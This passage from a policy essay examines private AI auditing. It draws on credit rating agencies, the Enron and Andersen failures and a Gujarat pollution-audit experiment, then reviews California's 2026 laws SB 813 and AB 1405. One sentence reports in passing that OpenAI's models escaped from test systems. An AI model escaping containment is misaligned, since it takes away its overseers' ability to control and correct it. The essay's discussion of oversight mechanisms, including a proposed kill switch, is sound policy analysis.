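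### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Ball recognises that private bodies would need to recruit people from the AI industry, some of whom would still own shares in it. He suggests making them sell those shares and limiting the number of industry recruits. Fees can also create conflicts of interest, because an auditor that depends on a client's money has reason to avoid reporting bad news, which has been a serious problem at credit rating agencies.

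Investors used to pay the rating agencies for bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 article. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began to charge them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

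Concern for their reputations did not stop the rating agencies from later giving their highest rating to thousands of securities based on risky mortgages. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Competition made credit ratings worse, which is a serious problem for a design that relies on competition. In a 2011 article, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that where a third agency, Fitch, took more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. An issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could more easily switch to another.

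Financial auditors have had similar failures. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Both companies collapsed. Congress then restricted the other work that auditors could do for companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits examined, though the inspectors select many audits because they are riskier.

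Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, which made it harder to punish any of them. In 2005 federal prosecutors decided not to put KPMG on trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms. Ball's commission could face the same problem. If one private body certified most frontier developers, officials would hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once.

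Voluntary audits can still be informative. When Britain stopped requiring audits for many private companies, Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that companies that continued to be audited received better credit ratings. Companies chose audits partly to convince lenders, who would lose money if the accounts were false. Businesses that buy AI models may similarly favour developers with a good audit, but they have much less reason to care about harm to outsiders.

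Changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For some of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

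Assigning auditors in this way would end the competition for clients that Ball wants. An official body would also have to run the fund and assign the auditors, though that requires far less judgment than deciding whether a model is safe. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI than for a factory chimney, because experts disagree about what to measure.

### Regulating large developers instead of models

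Many proposals for AI regulation apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan instead proposed regulating large developers as companies, which would be identified by something like their annual spending on AI research and development.

Ball's framework gives the main reasons. A computing threshold that covers only the leading models today will cover much smaller companies' models in a few years. Thresholds can also miss important models. Some "reasoning" models, which developers improved with large amounts of extra training after the initial stage, were among the best in the world but fell below the legal thresholds. Developers also update their models almost every week, so it is not always clear when an updated model counts as a new one.

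A law that covers the company can regulate its security and internal use of models as well as the products it sells. Such a law would have applied to the test systems from which OpenAI's models escaped. It would also address Sacks's complaint about a start-up that adapts a large open-weight model, because the start-up would spend too little to be covered. But it would also miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by copying a leading developer's methods. Officials would need to treat related companies as one, or a developer could avoid the law by dividing its spending among them.

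Ball's positions on California's bills are consistent with these views. He opposed SB 1047, which used training cost and computing power to determine which models it covered, exposed developers to liability for their customers' misuse, and in early drafts created a new agency. In 2025, after working at the White House, he supported SB 53 and praised its drafters for their "respect for technical reality" and "legislative restraint". SB 53 is lighter, creates no new regulator, and places its main duties on large companies. The bills had changed more than his views, though his framework does say that a free society may legitimately guard against catastrophic misuse of new AI abilities.

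### California's 2026 audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on private auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 was originally very similar to Ball's framework. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured somebody, its developer and the businesses using it would have been liable only for intentional misconduct.

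The committee objected that immunity would remove a company's reason to stay careful after certification. In its example, a company finds a serious fault in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and owes nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them. The committee also expected private bodies to compete by lowering their standards. It had no evidence of this from AI, but the history of credit ratings supports it.

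The bill's origin also shows that private governance can attract rent-seeking. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball held a fellowship when he published his framework. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. Fathom may have sincerely believed in the idea, as Yandle's Baptists do, but it would also have gained from a law that made certificates valuable.

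The bill's author soon agreed to replace immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A victim could challenge that presumption with evidence. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law contains neither the presumption nor the commission. The table compares the final law with Ball's framework and the original bill.

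| Feature | Ball's framework | SB 813 as introduced | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the private bodies | A new commission | The attorney general | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Whether developers must use them | No | No | No |
| What a developer gains in court | Protection from tort claims over misuse, except for gross negligence or worse | Protection from injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | The court may take the audit into account |

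The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". They will have to show technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may still pay them at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Even so, a developer can hire a more agreeable auditor the following year, which gives auditors a reason to please their clients, as rating agencies had.

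AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, these auditors must register with the same agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest, or negotiate for a job there during the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors also may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

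Stigler's theory implies that established auditors would welcome a rule that limits their competition. Registration looks like a low barrier because it mostly requires information and a fee, but the agency could raise that barrier through later regulations.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework". Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 makes developers hire an auditor, despite the article's title, and SB 813 explicitly lets them operate in California without an audit. An audit may help a company defend itself against a lawsuit, but nobody knows how much weight judges will give it. Ball expected protection from lawsuits to persuade developers to accept oversight, but California removed most of that protection and did not make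 oversight mandatory instead.

OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), though it had opposed SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the new laws because it feared that California's audit rules would conflict with emerging national and international standards.

On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to finish much of this work in 2027, ahead of the deadlines in the laws. Mondaq reports that he also gave it until 16 November 2026 to advise, with help from national experts, on stronger measures. These included placing independent verifiers inside frontier developers, as Amodei has proposed, having the verifiers check the companies' safety frameworks, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. If California made such verification compulsory,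 its system would be closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market than to Ball's voluntary one.
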